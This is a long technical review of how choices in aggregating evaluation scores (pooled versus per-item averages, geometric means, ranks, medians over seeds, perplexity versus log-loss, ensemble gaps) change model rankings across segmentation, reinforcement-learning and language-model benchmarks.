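They trained 15 models and evaluated them on 12 datasets of street scenes, everyday photographs and aerial images. To compare the metrics, they averaged each model's rank over ten of the datasets. Ranking by the image-within-class score instead of the dataset score changed the order only slightly, and the two image-based scores gave the same order.

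However, averaging ranks over ten datasets can hide reversals on a single dataset. The table compares two models on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes.

| Score on Cityscapes (%) | DeepLabV3 | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, by dataset | 81.5 | 65.6 |
| Trucks, by image | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| All classes, by dataset | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| All classes, by image within class | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| All classes, by image | 75.3 | 75.4 |

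UNet does badly on large trucks close to the camera, which fill many pixels, but finds small objects well. Its deficit on trucks shrinks from 16 points to one when each image counts equally. It leads by only 0.1 points on the image score for all classes.

The ranking reverses more clearly when the same model is trained with different objectives. Wang and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ once to optimise pooled IoU and once to optimise per-image IoU. On Cityscapes, the pooled objective gave a higher dataset score (81.2 versus 80.3) but a lower image score (75.3 versus 76.3). *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) similarly notes that methods designed to maximise image-level scores may lower dataset-level ones. A developer who trains for one order of aggregation and reports the other can therefore make a model look worse than it needs to.

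*MedSegBenchmarker* (Borst, Horn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test, using medical images. The team kept the pixel counts for every image so that they could recalculate the Dice score without running the models again. They compared up to eleven models on skin lesions, bowel polyps and ultrasound images of the heart, each at two resolutions. Switching from pooled pixels to an average over images changed the best model in three of the six settings, namely skin lesions at both resolutions and polyps at the lower one. The rank correlations between the two methods were nevertheless at least 0.93. Rank correlation across all the models can be high even when the best model changes, especially if the leaders are close. Training noise cannot explain the changes, because both methods scored the same predictions, but a new sample of patients might produce another order.

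Scores averaged by image can also hide severe failures. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models on the PASCAL Context dataset. The models scored between 46% and 60% when results were averaged by image within class, but every model scored zero on the worst 1% of images for each class.

### Images without the object

Scoring each image separately can produce undefined scores. If a class is absent from both the image and the prediction, its IoU is 0/0. Summing intersections and unions over all images before dividing avoids this problem, because such an image adds nothing to either sum. If the model predicts even one pixel of a class that is absent from the image, the image's IoU for that class is zero.

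Wang and colleagues leave out a class when it is absent from an image's true labels, even if the model predicted it. They argue that a few stray pixels should not count as a total failure, and that the model is still penalized for them because each is a missed pixel of the correct class. An earlier definition, by Csurka and colleagues in 2013, assigns a zero to every class that the model wrongly predicts. For DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, the image-within-class score is 70.2% under the newer rule and 56.1% under the older one. This difference of 14.1 points is larger than the 10.7 points between the model's pooled dataset score, 80.9%, and its image-within-class score under the newer rule. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the scores are 46.5% under the newer rule and 20.2% under the older one.

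The argument about stray pixels does not apply to tasks with only one class of interest, where no other class records the error. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues offer a version that gives 0 for marking an absent object and 1 for correctly marking nothing. Borst and colleagues instead exclude images where the true and predicted regions are both empty. *Gate AI* (2026), which tests the detection of attacks on language models, reports both a pooled F1 and an average over its source datasets, but skips sources that contain only attacks or only harmless items. The wafer study sets F1 to zero when a class appears in neither the labels nor the predictions, which on a small sample would lower the score of a system that made no mistakes.

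Another solution is to score presence separately. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a Meta model that finds every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow bus". In its Gold test set, 84% of the image-phrase pairs have no matching object. The evaluation pools the correct, false and missed objects from the remaining pairs into one F1 score at each of ten levels of required overlap. It then multiplies the average of these scores by a correlation that measures how well the model recognises whether the object is present. The paper also reports an F1 averaged over the pairs, but the pooled F1 is its main measure of how well the model locates objects.

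*Falcon Perception* (2026), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, uses macro F1 as its headline metric, reporting 68.0 for its own model and 62.3 for SAM 3. SAM 3's developers reported an average pooled F1 of 66.1 on the Gold set. The 68.0 and 66.1 are not directly comparable because they come from different formulas, and Falcon's lead in macro F1 does not by itself imply a lead in pooled F1.

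The format of a model's output can also limit how its scores can be aggregated. SAM 3 handles one phrase at a time, so its regions for "car" and "truck" may overlap. The usual pooled score for several classes requires each pixel to have a single class. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) therefore averages SAM 3's scores within each phrase and then across phrases. Pooling would have required adding a rule to the model's output that assigns each overlapping pixel to one class.

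Scores for single images are noisy, but an average over hundreds of them can be stable. Wang and colleagues trained each of 15 models three times on Cityscapes, and for 13 of them the image score varied less between runs than the dataset score did. This is likely in part because a few large objects can dominate the pooled result for a rare class. Scores for the worst 1% of images were much less stable, with standard deviations of up to 2.3 points, and the researchers suggest using the worst 5% or more on small datasets. These figures cover only variation between training runs. An evaluator needs each image's score or pixel counts to estimate how much a result depends on the choice of test images.

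## Combined scores on benchmarks with many tasks and random seeds

Benchmarks with many tasks usually report one combined score for each model. If the tasks use different units or scales, evaluators first put the results on a common scale, often by dividing each model's error by that of a reference model. They then combine the results across tasks with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean, a median, an interquartile mean or an average of ranks. This choice can change which model ranks first, although on several recent benchmarks it made little difference to the ranking. When each task is run with several random seeds, averaging over seeds and then taking the median over tasks generally gives a different number from taking the median over tasks for each seed and then averaging.

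### Putting tasks on a common scale

GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three prominent language benchmarks, use the arithmetic mean by default, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). Every MMLU score is a percentage of correct answers, so the scores can be averaged without conversion. But a plain average is still a choice of weights because it treats every test item as equally valuable, as Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*.

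When scores on different scales are averaged, those that vary most have the most influence on the result. Brain-Score, which compares image models with the vision of humans and other primates, averages a neural score and a behavioural score. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* that behavioural scores explained 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural scores only 33%. The two models with the highest overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the neural score.

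Researchers who train game-playing agents usually rescale each game's scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, instead assigns 0 to the worst average result among the competing methods and 1 to the best. Another option is to subtract the average over all models and divide by the standard deviation, but Ahlert and colleagues note that a model's score then changes whenever someone adds another model.

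All three conversions are linear within a task, so rescaling each seed's score and then averaging gives the same result as rescaling the average. But the conversions affect how much each task counts. If humans barely beat random play at a game, the divisor is small and a good agent can score many times the human level.

### Five summaries of the same results

The table shows invented scores for three models on eight games, where 1 is human level.

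| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games 1 to 4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0.75 |
| Games 5 to 8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 8.0 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.25 | 1.38 | 2.38 |

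Model A wins on the arithmetic mean because of one game. The geometric mean multiplies the R scores together and takes the R-th root. This is the same as averaging the logarithms and then undoing the logarithm:

G = (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_R)^(1/R) = exp[ (1/R) Σ log xᵣ ]

The logarithm is concave, so the geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean. It reduces the influence of the 8.0, but A still leads. A single zero makes the score zero, as it does for C. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which uses a geometric mean to rate the software around AI agents, states both properties for its own index.

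C has the highest median, even though it scores zero in three of the eight games. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest, which excludes A's outlier but includes one of C's three zeros. B has the highest interquartile mean. It also has the best average rank, because it beats A in seven games and C in six.

Because the lead changes from game to game here, the choice of summary depends on whether a very large win in one game should make up for small deficits in several others.

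### Why the reference matters for arithmetic means

Many benchmarks divide each model's error by a reference model's error. Suppose model A's error is half of model B's on one task and twice model B's on another.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error divided by B's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B's error divided by A's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

A's average error ratio is 1.25 with B as the reference, so A looks 25% worse, but B looks 25% worse when A is the reference. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases, so A and B are tied.

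When each model's errors are divided by those of a reference and the ratios are combined with a geometric mean, the choice of reference does not affect the order of the models. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so model j's combined ratio is Gⱼ/G_b, where Gⱼ is the geometric mean of model j's errors and G_b is that of the reference. Changing the reference therefore multiplies every model's combined ratio by the same factor.

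Papers still report arithmetic means of relative changes. *1GC-7RC* (2026) scores AI agents on seven research tasks by their average relative improvement over a baseline. The improvement cannot exceed 100% on tasks that measure error, because error cannot fall below zero, but it can be much larger on tasks where higher scores are better and the baseline is low. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports an average gain of 36.1% over direct prompting across 19 pairs of models and benchmarks, and warns that a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. For example, an increase from 2% to 4% correct counts as a 100% gain, the same as an increase from 40% to 80%.

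The order of calculation also matters when a score is a product. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, calculates its structure score for each task before averaging, and notes that multiplying the averaged components would estimate a different quantity. For a product of two components, the two methods differ by the covariance of the components across tasks. If two models have the same average on each component, calculating the product per task therefore gives a higher score to the one that does well on both components in the same tasks than to the one that does well on them in different tasks.

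### Skill scores in OpenMHC

Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, tested how much such choices affect a real ranking. Their benchmark uses phone and watch data from 11,894 people. Models predict 32 health and behaviour outcomes, fill in missing sensor readings, and forecast the next 24 hours. The results include heart rates, step counts and correlations, so the team combines them in a skill score. For model j and reference model b:

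Sⱼ = 1 − geometric mean over tasks r of clip(Eᵣⱼ / Eᵣ_b, 0.01, 100)

E is the error, which is 1 minus the measure when the measure's best value is 1. The clip function replaces ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100, so that no single task can dominate the score. A skill score of 0 means the model is as good as the reference, and 0.2 means its error is 20% lower by the geometric mean. The formula follows *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) also reports this type of skill score.

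Schuetz and colleagues recalculated the scores with three reference models and three clipping ranges for each of the three groups of tasks, for a total of 27 combinations. Every combination kept the same best model and the same top three. Part of this stability follows from algebra, because the choice of reference cannot affect the ranking unless some ratios are clipped, as Shchur and colleagues note. The standard range clipped none of the ratios in prediction, 1.8% in filling gaps and 0.17% in forecasting. The test therefore mostly shows that clipping had little effect on the top ranks.

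In a harder test, the team changed the accuracy measure for the 13 yes-or-no outcomes. They replaced the area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to how rare an outcome is, with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Individual skill scores shifted by up to 8.45 points, twice the winner's lead of 4.2 points. The best model and the top three still stayed the same, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.929. With eight models, that is equivalent to three pairs of neighbours trading places, or one model moving two places. The order by average rank did not change.

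The choice between skill score and average rank did affect second place in the prediction tasks:

| Model | Average rank | Skill score (%) | Demographics (%) | Medical conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM-2 | 2.43 | 16.5 | 41.1 | −1.3 |
| MultiRocket | 3.53 | 8.1 | 27.7 | −4.8 |
| XGBoost | 3.65 | 12.3 | 47.1 | −1.8 |

XGBoost's large lead in predicting demographics raises its skill score, which takes the size of a lead into account. MultiRocket is slightly ahead on average rank, but the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

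A stable ranking can still hide a lot of variation. LSM-2 is best overall, but no model beat the simple linear reference on medical conditions. The differences are larger in the gap-filling task. Filling every gap with the most common value gives an overall skill score of −27%, but the score is +47% on activity data, where many readings are zero, and −381% on sleep data, where the error is almost five times that of the reference.

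### When the choice of average changes a ranking

In other recent benchmarks, the method of combining scores also had little effect on rankings. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combines the energy that language models use on seven benchmarks. Rankings by sum and by geometric mean had correlations of 0.985 to 0.995. The paper argues for the geometric mean because a benchmark with longer answers would dominate the sum, and because changing a benchmark's number of questions rescales every model's geometric mean equally. *ATLAS* (2026) ranked 26 language models on long texts by harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means. The correlations were at least 0.995, and no model moved more than three places.

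Brain-Score is a counterexample. Ahlert and colleagues found that its standard ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with a ranking based on average scores, after each score was divided by its standard deviation, but only 0.47 with one based on average ranks.

The difference probably comes from how similarly the tasks rank the models. If every task ranks them in the same order, any of these averages will reproduce that order. On Brain-Score, the average correlation between pairs of measures was only 0.198 among the 80 models with complete results. A benchmark designer can calculate such correlations before choosing how to combine the scores, and the choice is likely to matter when they are low.

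### Uneven performance across subjects

A benchmark average can also be a poor guide to performance in particular subjects, even if the ranking is stable. The HARMONY measure of Uzunoğlu and colleagues addresses this problem. They first group questions on which a model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers. Let group i contain a share wᵢ of the questions, let aᵢ be the model's accuracy on it, and let μ be the overall accuracy. For k groups, HARMONY is

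Kᵢ = exp[ −((aᵢ − μ)/b)² ]

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ

H = −(1/log k) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is close to 1 for groups with near-average accuracy and falls towards 0 for groups far from the average. The constant b, which determines what counts as far, is about 1.5 times the median distance of the groups' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02. H is an entropy that measures how evenly the shares p are spread, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when all the shares are equal.

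HARMONY varied substantially across the study's 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families. On benchmarks where average HARMONY was lower, it also tended to vary more from model to model (correlation −0.785). Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. As two OLMo 2 models trained on more text, their HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, but their average accuracy changed only slightly and so did not show this change in how their performance was spread.

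A model can have a high HARMONY even when its accuracy varies widely between groups. With four groups of equal size, a model with accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 40% has an average of 70% and a HARMONY of 0.79. A model with accuracies of 50%, 50%, 90% and 90% has the same average and a larger variance, but its HARMONY is 1 because every group is exactly 20 points from the average. Publishing each group's accuracy alongside HARMONY would reveal such cases.

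### Averaging seeds before or after taking a median

Unlike a plain mean over equal numbers of seeds, a median over tasks depends on whether the evaluator averages the seeds first:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average of the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Task B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median over tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging the seeds first gives a median of 0.5, while taking the median for each seed and then averaging gives 0. If both scores on task C were 1 instead of 0, the first method would still give 0.5 but the second would give 1. The median is neither convex nor concave, so either method can give the higher score.

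Taking the median for each seed makes sense when a seed stands for one model that attempts all the tasks. In Atari research, however, developers usually train a separate agent for each game, so the pairing of runs across games is arbitrary. Swapping the two results for task B would give medians of 0 and 1, raising their average from 0 to 0.5.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually averaged the scores from all runs of each game and then took the median over games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that this median is biased when there are few runs. Noise in the averages affects which game is in the middle, so the expected median of the noisy averages differs from the median of the true ones. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. For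 the algorithm SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor. They estimated that reliable medians would require 50 to 100 runs per game, while most studies used three to five.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended pooling the runs from all games and taking the interquartile mean. It has much less bias than the median and needs fewer runs to detect an improvement. On the longer version of the Atari benchmark, the interquartile mean and the median ranked some algorithms differently.

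Their method remains common. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) applies it to 26 games with five seeds each, because easy games such as Breakout and Boxing would inflate a plain mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) first averages scores across the modified versions of each game, so that games with more versions do not get more weight, and then pools seeds and games. *FERPO* (2026) had 7 to 20 seeds per task on one set of 22 tasks. It gives each task a weight of 1/22 and divides that weight among the task's seeds before discarding the extreme scores.

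Pooling also changes which failures affect the score. Suppose an algorithm scores 1 on four of five seeds and 0 on the fifth, on every task. Averaging over seeds first gives 0.8 for each task, so the interquartile mean is also 0.8. If the runs are pooled instead, the failures are the lowest 20% of scores. The interquartile mean discards the lowest 25%, so it is 1.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran nine seeds and left out the two best and the two worst, explaining that results in several settings were heavy-tailed or fell into two clusters. The resulting score is a stable measure of a typical run, but it would hide as many as two failed runs out of nine, which matters for safety research. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which keeps such failures visible. All these methods combine the seeds' scores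 rather than averaging their predictions into a single forecast.

### Average ranks and the effect of adding a model

Ranking the models on each task and then averaging the ranks avoids the problem of scales. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) argues for this approach with an example of three systems and six tasks, where lower values are better. System A has the lowest total, 16.72 against 20.23 for C. But C has the best rank on three tasks and a rank sum of 11, against 13 for A. A's total is lower because of a single task with values between 10 and 15, and without that task C would have the lowest total too.

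They also tested how well each method resists corrupted data, using 20 simulated systems on 20 tasks with 20 test cases each. In some tasks, they replaced the scores with ones that tended to rank the systems in reverse order. The ranking by average score became mostly wrong after 2 to 5 corrupted tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed. Pooling the ranks from all test cases gave an equally wrong ranking after 5 to 10 corrupted tasks. Combining ranks within each task and then across tasks was the most robust method, and its ranking became equally wrong after 10 or 11.

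Current benchmarks usually average some results before ranking. *BrainWideBench* (2026), which uses recordings of brain activity, averages results over five seeds and takes statistical significance into account when ranking. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) averages over the datasets within each task, ranks the models separately for each measure, and then averages the ranks.

Ranks ignore the size of a lead, and they can change when someone adds a model. Shchur and colleagues describe both drawbacks for the closely related win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models by accuracy, speed and length of output on MMLU's questions on world history, and averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, moved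 GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude down to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank for speed and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

One alternative is pairwise majority, in which model A beats model B if A is better on more measures. Other models don't affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

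Gordienko and colleagues identify three conditions, each of which rules out cycles. The first two also require an odd number of measures.

- **Single peak:** the models can be arranged on a line so that each measure has one favourite and rates models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- **Separable groups:** any set of three or more models can be split into two parts so that each measure puts one part entirely above the other.
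- **Near-agreement:** any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

On MMLU, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested. The single-peak condition held in all subjects for 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy measures, but for 33% of those that included speed or length. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a majority ranking without cycles. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 had such a ranking.

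These guarantees do not extend to average ranks. Suppose that two measures rank four models in the order A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. These rankings satisfy the single-peak condition. When only A and B are ranked, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Adding C and D worsens A's average to 2.00 and leaves B's at 1.67, so B moves ahead. By pairwise majority, A beats B two to one in both cases.

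If the majority results form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, they recommend a shortlist of the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Users can then choose from the shortlist based on what they need most, such as accuracy.

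## Log-loss and perplexity across text domains and training runs

Log-loss is the standard score for how well a language model predicts text, and perplexity is its exponential. Averaging log-loss over several kinds of text leaves no Jensen gap once the weights are fixed. A gap appears when an evaluator converts each domain's log-loss to perplexity before averaging. This gap can change which model looks better. There is also a gap between training runs, because the average log-loss of several models is higher than the log-loss of their combined prediction unless they all predict the same thing.

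### From log-loss to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The log-loss for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. For a text of T tokens with probabilities pₜ:

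log-loss per token: L = −(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ

perplexity = exp(L)

A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss. Because the exponential is convex, the average of several perplexities is never below the perplexity computed from their average log-loss. The table shows two models on two domains of equal weight.

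| | Perplexity, domain 1 | Perplexity, domain 2 | Average log-loss | Perplexity of that average (average first) | Average of the perplexities (transform first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 3.00 | 20 | 25 |
| Model B | 21 | 21 | 3.04 | 21 | 21 |

Model A wins if the evaluator averages the log-losses before converting to perplexity, and model B wins if the evaluator converts first. The first method gives the geometric mean of the domain perplexities, so doubling either domain's perplexity has the same effect on the result. The second gives their arithmetic mean, which rises more when the worse domain's perplexity doubles. Doubling A's perplexity of 40 would raise the arithmetic mean by 20, while doubling its perplexity of 10 would raise it by only 5.

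Averaging the log-losses before exponentiating is the natural way to measure fit to a mixed body of text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so log-losses add, and A gives a higher probability than B to a text with equal amounts of both domains. The average of the perplexities has no such interpretation, but it better reveals a domain where a model fails badly.

### Weighting by token, document or domain

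An evaluator can give equal weight to every token, every document or every domain. Suppose one document has 900 tokens and a log-loss of 2, and another has 100 tokens and a log-loss of 4.

| | Average log-loss | Perplexity of that average | Average of the two perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per token | 2.2 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Equal weight per document | 3.0 | 20.1 | 31.0 |

Here the weights matter more than the order. Short documents often have a higher log-loss because the model has little earlier text to go on, so weighting documents equally tends to give a higher perplexity than weighting tokens equally. Document length can also explain differences between domains. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found high perplexities on short posts from the social network Gab and lower ones on long threads from the message board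 4chan, a difference they attribute mostly to document length.

### Paloma

Paloma, the benchmark in that study, covers 546 domains of English text and code from 16 sources. A domain may be a single Reddit forum, a programming language, a website or an academic field. The team aimed for 100,000 tokens per domain in both the validation and test samples, so that estimates for rare domains would be about as stable as those for common ones. Most sources with only one domain contributed a million tokens per sample.

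With this design, a source's weight in the pooled score depends on how finely its text is divided. One collection of academic papers has 167 domains and accounts for 27% of Paloma's tokens. C4, a filtered web crawl that developers often use for training, has one domain and accounts for 1.6%. For users who want a different mix, Magnusson and colleagues give a reweighting formula:

perplexity = exp( Σ_d α_d L_d )

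L_d is the log-loss on domain d, and α_d is the domain's share of the tokens in the corpus of interest. The formula averages the log-losses first. In the earlier example, model A loses its lead over model B once domain 2 makes up more than about 53.5% of the tokens. The team did not use reweighted scores for its own results, but anyone with the domain perplexities can calculate them, because the log-loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

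To test the effect of training data, Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different corpus. Three corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the other three also included curated sources such as academic papers. Perplexity pooled over the benchmark, excluding code and three fringe sources, already distinguished the web-only models from the others, but it did not show which parts of the benchmark they predicted poorly.

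The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers from one source but only 14 on academic papers from another. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have produced a perplexity of about 50,000. The arXiv sample contains a lot of LaTeX, the markup code for formulas, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the filters used to clean the web data may have removed such text completely. The high perplexity therefore reflects the format of the papers more than their subject matter.

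That source has seven domains, and the team averaged their perplexities. If the other six each had a perplexity of 20, the average perplexity would be about 55,900, and the perplexity of the average log-loss would be 82. Averaging the perplexities makes the failure obvious, but the result contains almost no information about the other six domains.

The breakdown also showed that more training sometimes made a model worse on some domains. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains, and another web-only model got worse on 43. The other four models had only six such cases in total. Even within a domain, a few common tokens can account for much of the loss. In text from 99 websites, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss.

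### Paloma in a 2026 comparison

Researchers still use Paloma to compare model designs. In *Dual Attention Residuals*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models with about a billion parameters each that differ in how later layers reuse the output of earlier ones. They pooled the log-loss over all tokens and stated that this was a micro average. Perplexity was 21.6 for the standard design, 20.7 for an existing alternative called Attention Residuals, and 20.3 for their own method. Their method also had the lowest perplexity on all 16 sources except 4chan.

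In their results by source, with each source weighted equally, going from the standard design to Attention Residuals lowers the perplexity of the average log-loss by 7% and the average of the perplexities by 28%. More than 95% of the larger drop comes from code, where perplexity falls from 41,242 to 24,986. All three models rank the same under both methods.

However, the results by source do not match the pooled scores. A pooled perplexity must lie between the lowest and highest source perplexities, but the lowest source figure is 26.3 and all three pooled scores are below 22. The two sets of figures must therefore be in different units or come from different text. Readers can run the same check on any paper that reports both pooled and by-source perplexities.

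### Bits per byte

Perplexity per token is not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, with a total log-loss of 40. The first model splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the second splits it into 20. The log-loss per token is then 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, so their perplexities are about 55 and 7.

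Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = total log-loss / (number of bytes × log 2)

Both models score 1.15. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this conversion on a validation set of 18,523 documents from web pages, books, code and other sources. Magnusson and colleagues prefer to give all models the same tokeniser, and use bits per byte when they can't. A model can usually produce the same text from several token sequences, and the score counts only one of them, but Magnusson and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting error is typically below 0.5%.

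Bits per byte involves no exponential, so averaging it over domains creates no Jensen gap, and only the weights matter. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports the score for each of eight languages, along with a macro average. Comparing languages is still difficult because scripts need different numbers of bytes per character. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one. The tokeniser also breaks unfamiliar scripts into many small pieces, which can lower per-token perplexity even if the model has never seen the language.

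Separate scores are especially useful while a model is changing. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes retraining a 27-billion-parameter model to read single bytes. After 100 steps, its score on English had fallen from 4.43 to 0.58 bits per byte, about the level of the original model, but its score on Chinese was still 2.02. The Chinese score took the rest of that training stage to reach 0.90. The average of the two scores at step 100 would have been 1.30, which is not close to either score.

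*Signal and Noise* (2025) scores a model by the bits per byte of the correct answer instead of by accuracy. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K maths problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP programming tasks. The ratio measures how clearly a benchmark separates models relative to random fluctuations in their scores.

### Averaging the losses or the predictions of several runs

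Log-loss is a convex function of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose two runs of the same model, trained with different seeds, give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss of each run, then average (transform first) | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Average probability, then log-loss (average first) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

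The average log-loss of 1.20 is the expected loss for one of the two runs, picked at random. The 0.69 is the log-loss of an ensemble, which runs both models and combines their predictions, using twice as much computation. Reporting 0.69 as the model's score would overstate how well a single run performs.

The spread of the runs' scores does not show how large this gap is. If we add a second question on which run 1 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 and run 2 gives it 0.9, both runs have an average log-loss of 1.20. The standard deviation between seeds is then zero, but the ensemble still scores 0.69. Readers therefore cannot estimate the ensemble's score from a paper that reports only a mean and standard deviation over seeds.

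*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) reports an example from insurance pricing, where the loss is Poisson deviance, which is also convex in the prediction. The average loss across five seeds was 0.28939, with a standard deviation of 0.00021, while their averaged prediction had a loss of 0.28903. Averaging the predictions therefore reduced the loss by 0.00036, which is more than the standard deviation across seeds.

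Many language-model ensembles average log-probabilities and then rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. If the example has only two possible answers, this method gives each answer 0.3 before rescaling and 0.5 afterwards. Without rescaling, the log-loss would be 1.20, the same as the runs' average, so the entire gain comes from rescaling. The two methods agree in this example but generally give different predictions.

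### How much of an ensemble's gain is the gap

Measured against the average member, the entire gain is the gap. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the relation as an identity that holds for either way of combining predictions:

average log-loss of the members = log-loss of the ensemble + gap

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) points out that an ensemble is guaranteed some gain whenever its members' predictions differ. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its existence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured it on recent web text for models trained with different seeds. The table gives some of their results as log-loss per byte, using natural logarithms.

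| Model family | Parameters | Seeds | Average member | Ensemble | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 6 | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.039 |
| Pythia | 405 million | 8 | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.026 |
| Delphi | 447 million | 3 | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.021 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.011 |

The gap is between 2% and 5% of the average member's loss in these rows, and it shrinks as models grow. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the gap's share of the avoidable loss rises with model size, from 9% to 14% in the Delphi family, after correcting for the small number of seeds. Their estimate depends on an assumed value for the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows exactly.

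A more demanding comparison is with one larger model that has as many parameters as the whole ensemble. In most of their tests, the larger model still had the lower loss, although its advantage generally narrowed as the models grew. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that ensembles did better when training text was scarce. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, repeated many times. One model had a log-loss of 3.57 per token and an ensemble of eight had 3.32, which lowers perplexity from 35.5 to 27.7. They estimated that a single model of unlimited size would reach a log-loss of 3.43. The two studies' results probably differ because Kim and colleagues repeated their data and tuned carefully against overfitting.

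Kim and colleagues also found that the best training settings for a single model were not the best for a large ensemble. Large ensembles did better when each member was trained on the data more times and with weaker protection against overfitting. Tuning the settings for the ensemble lowered the estimated loss of a very large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. A developer who ranks settings by the loss of single runs can therefore choose the wrong ones for an ensemble.

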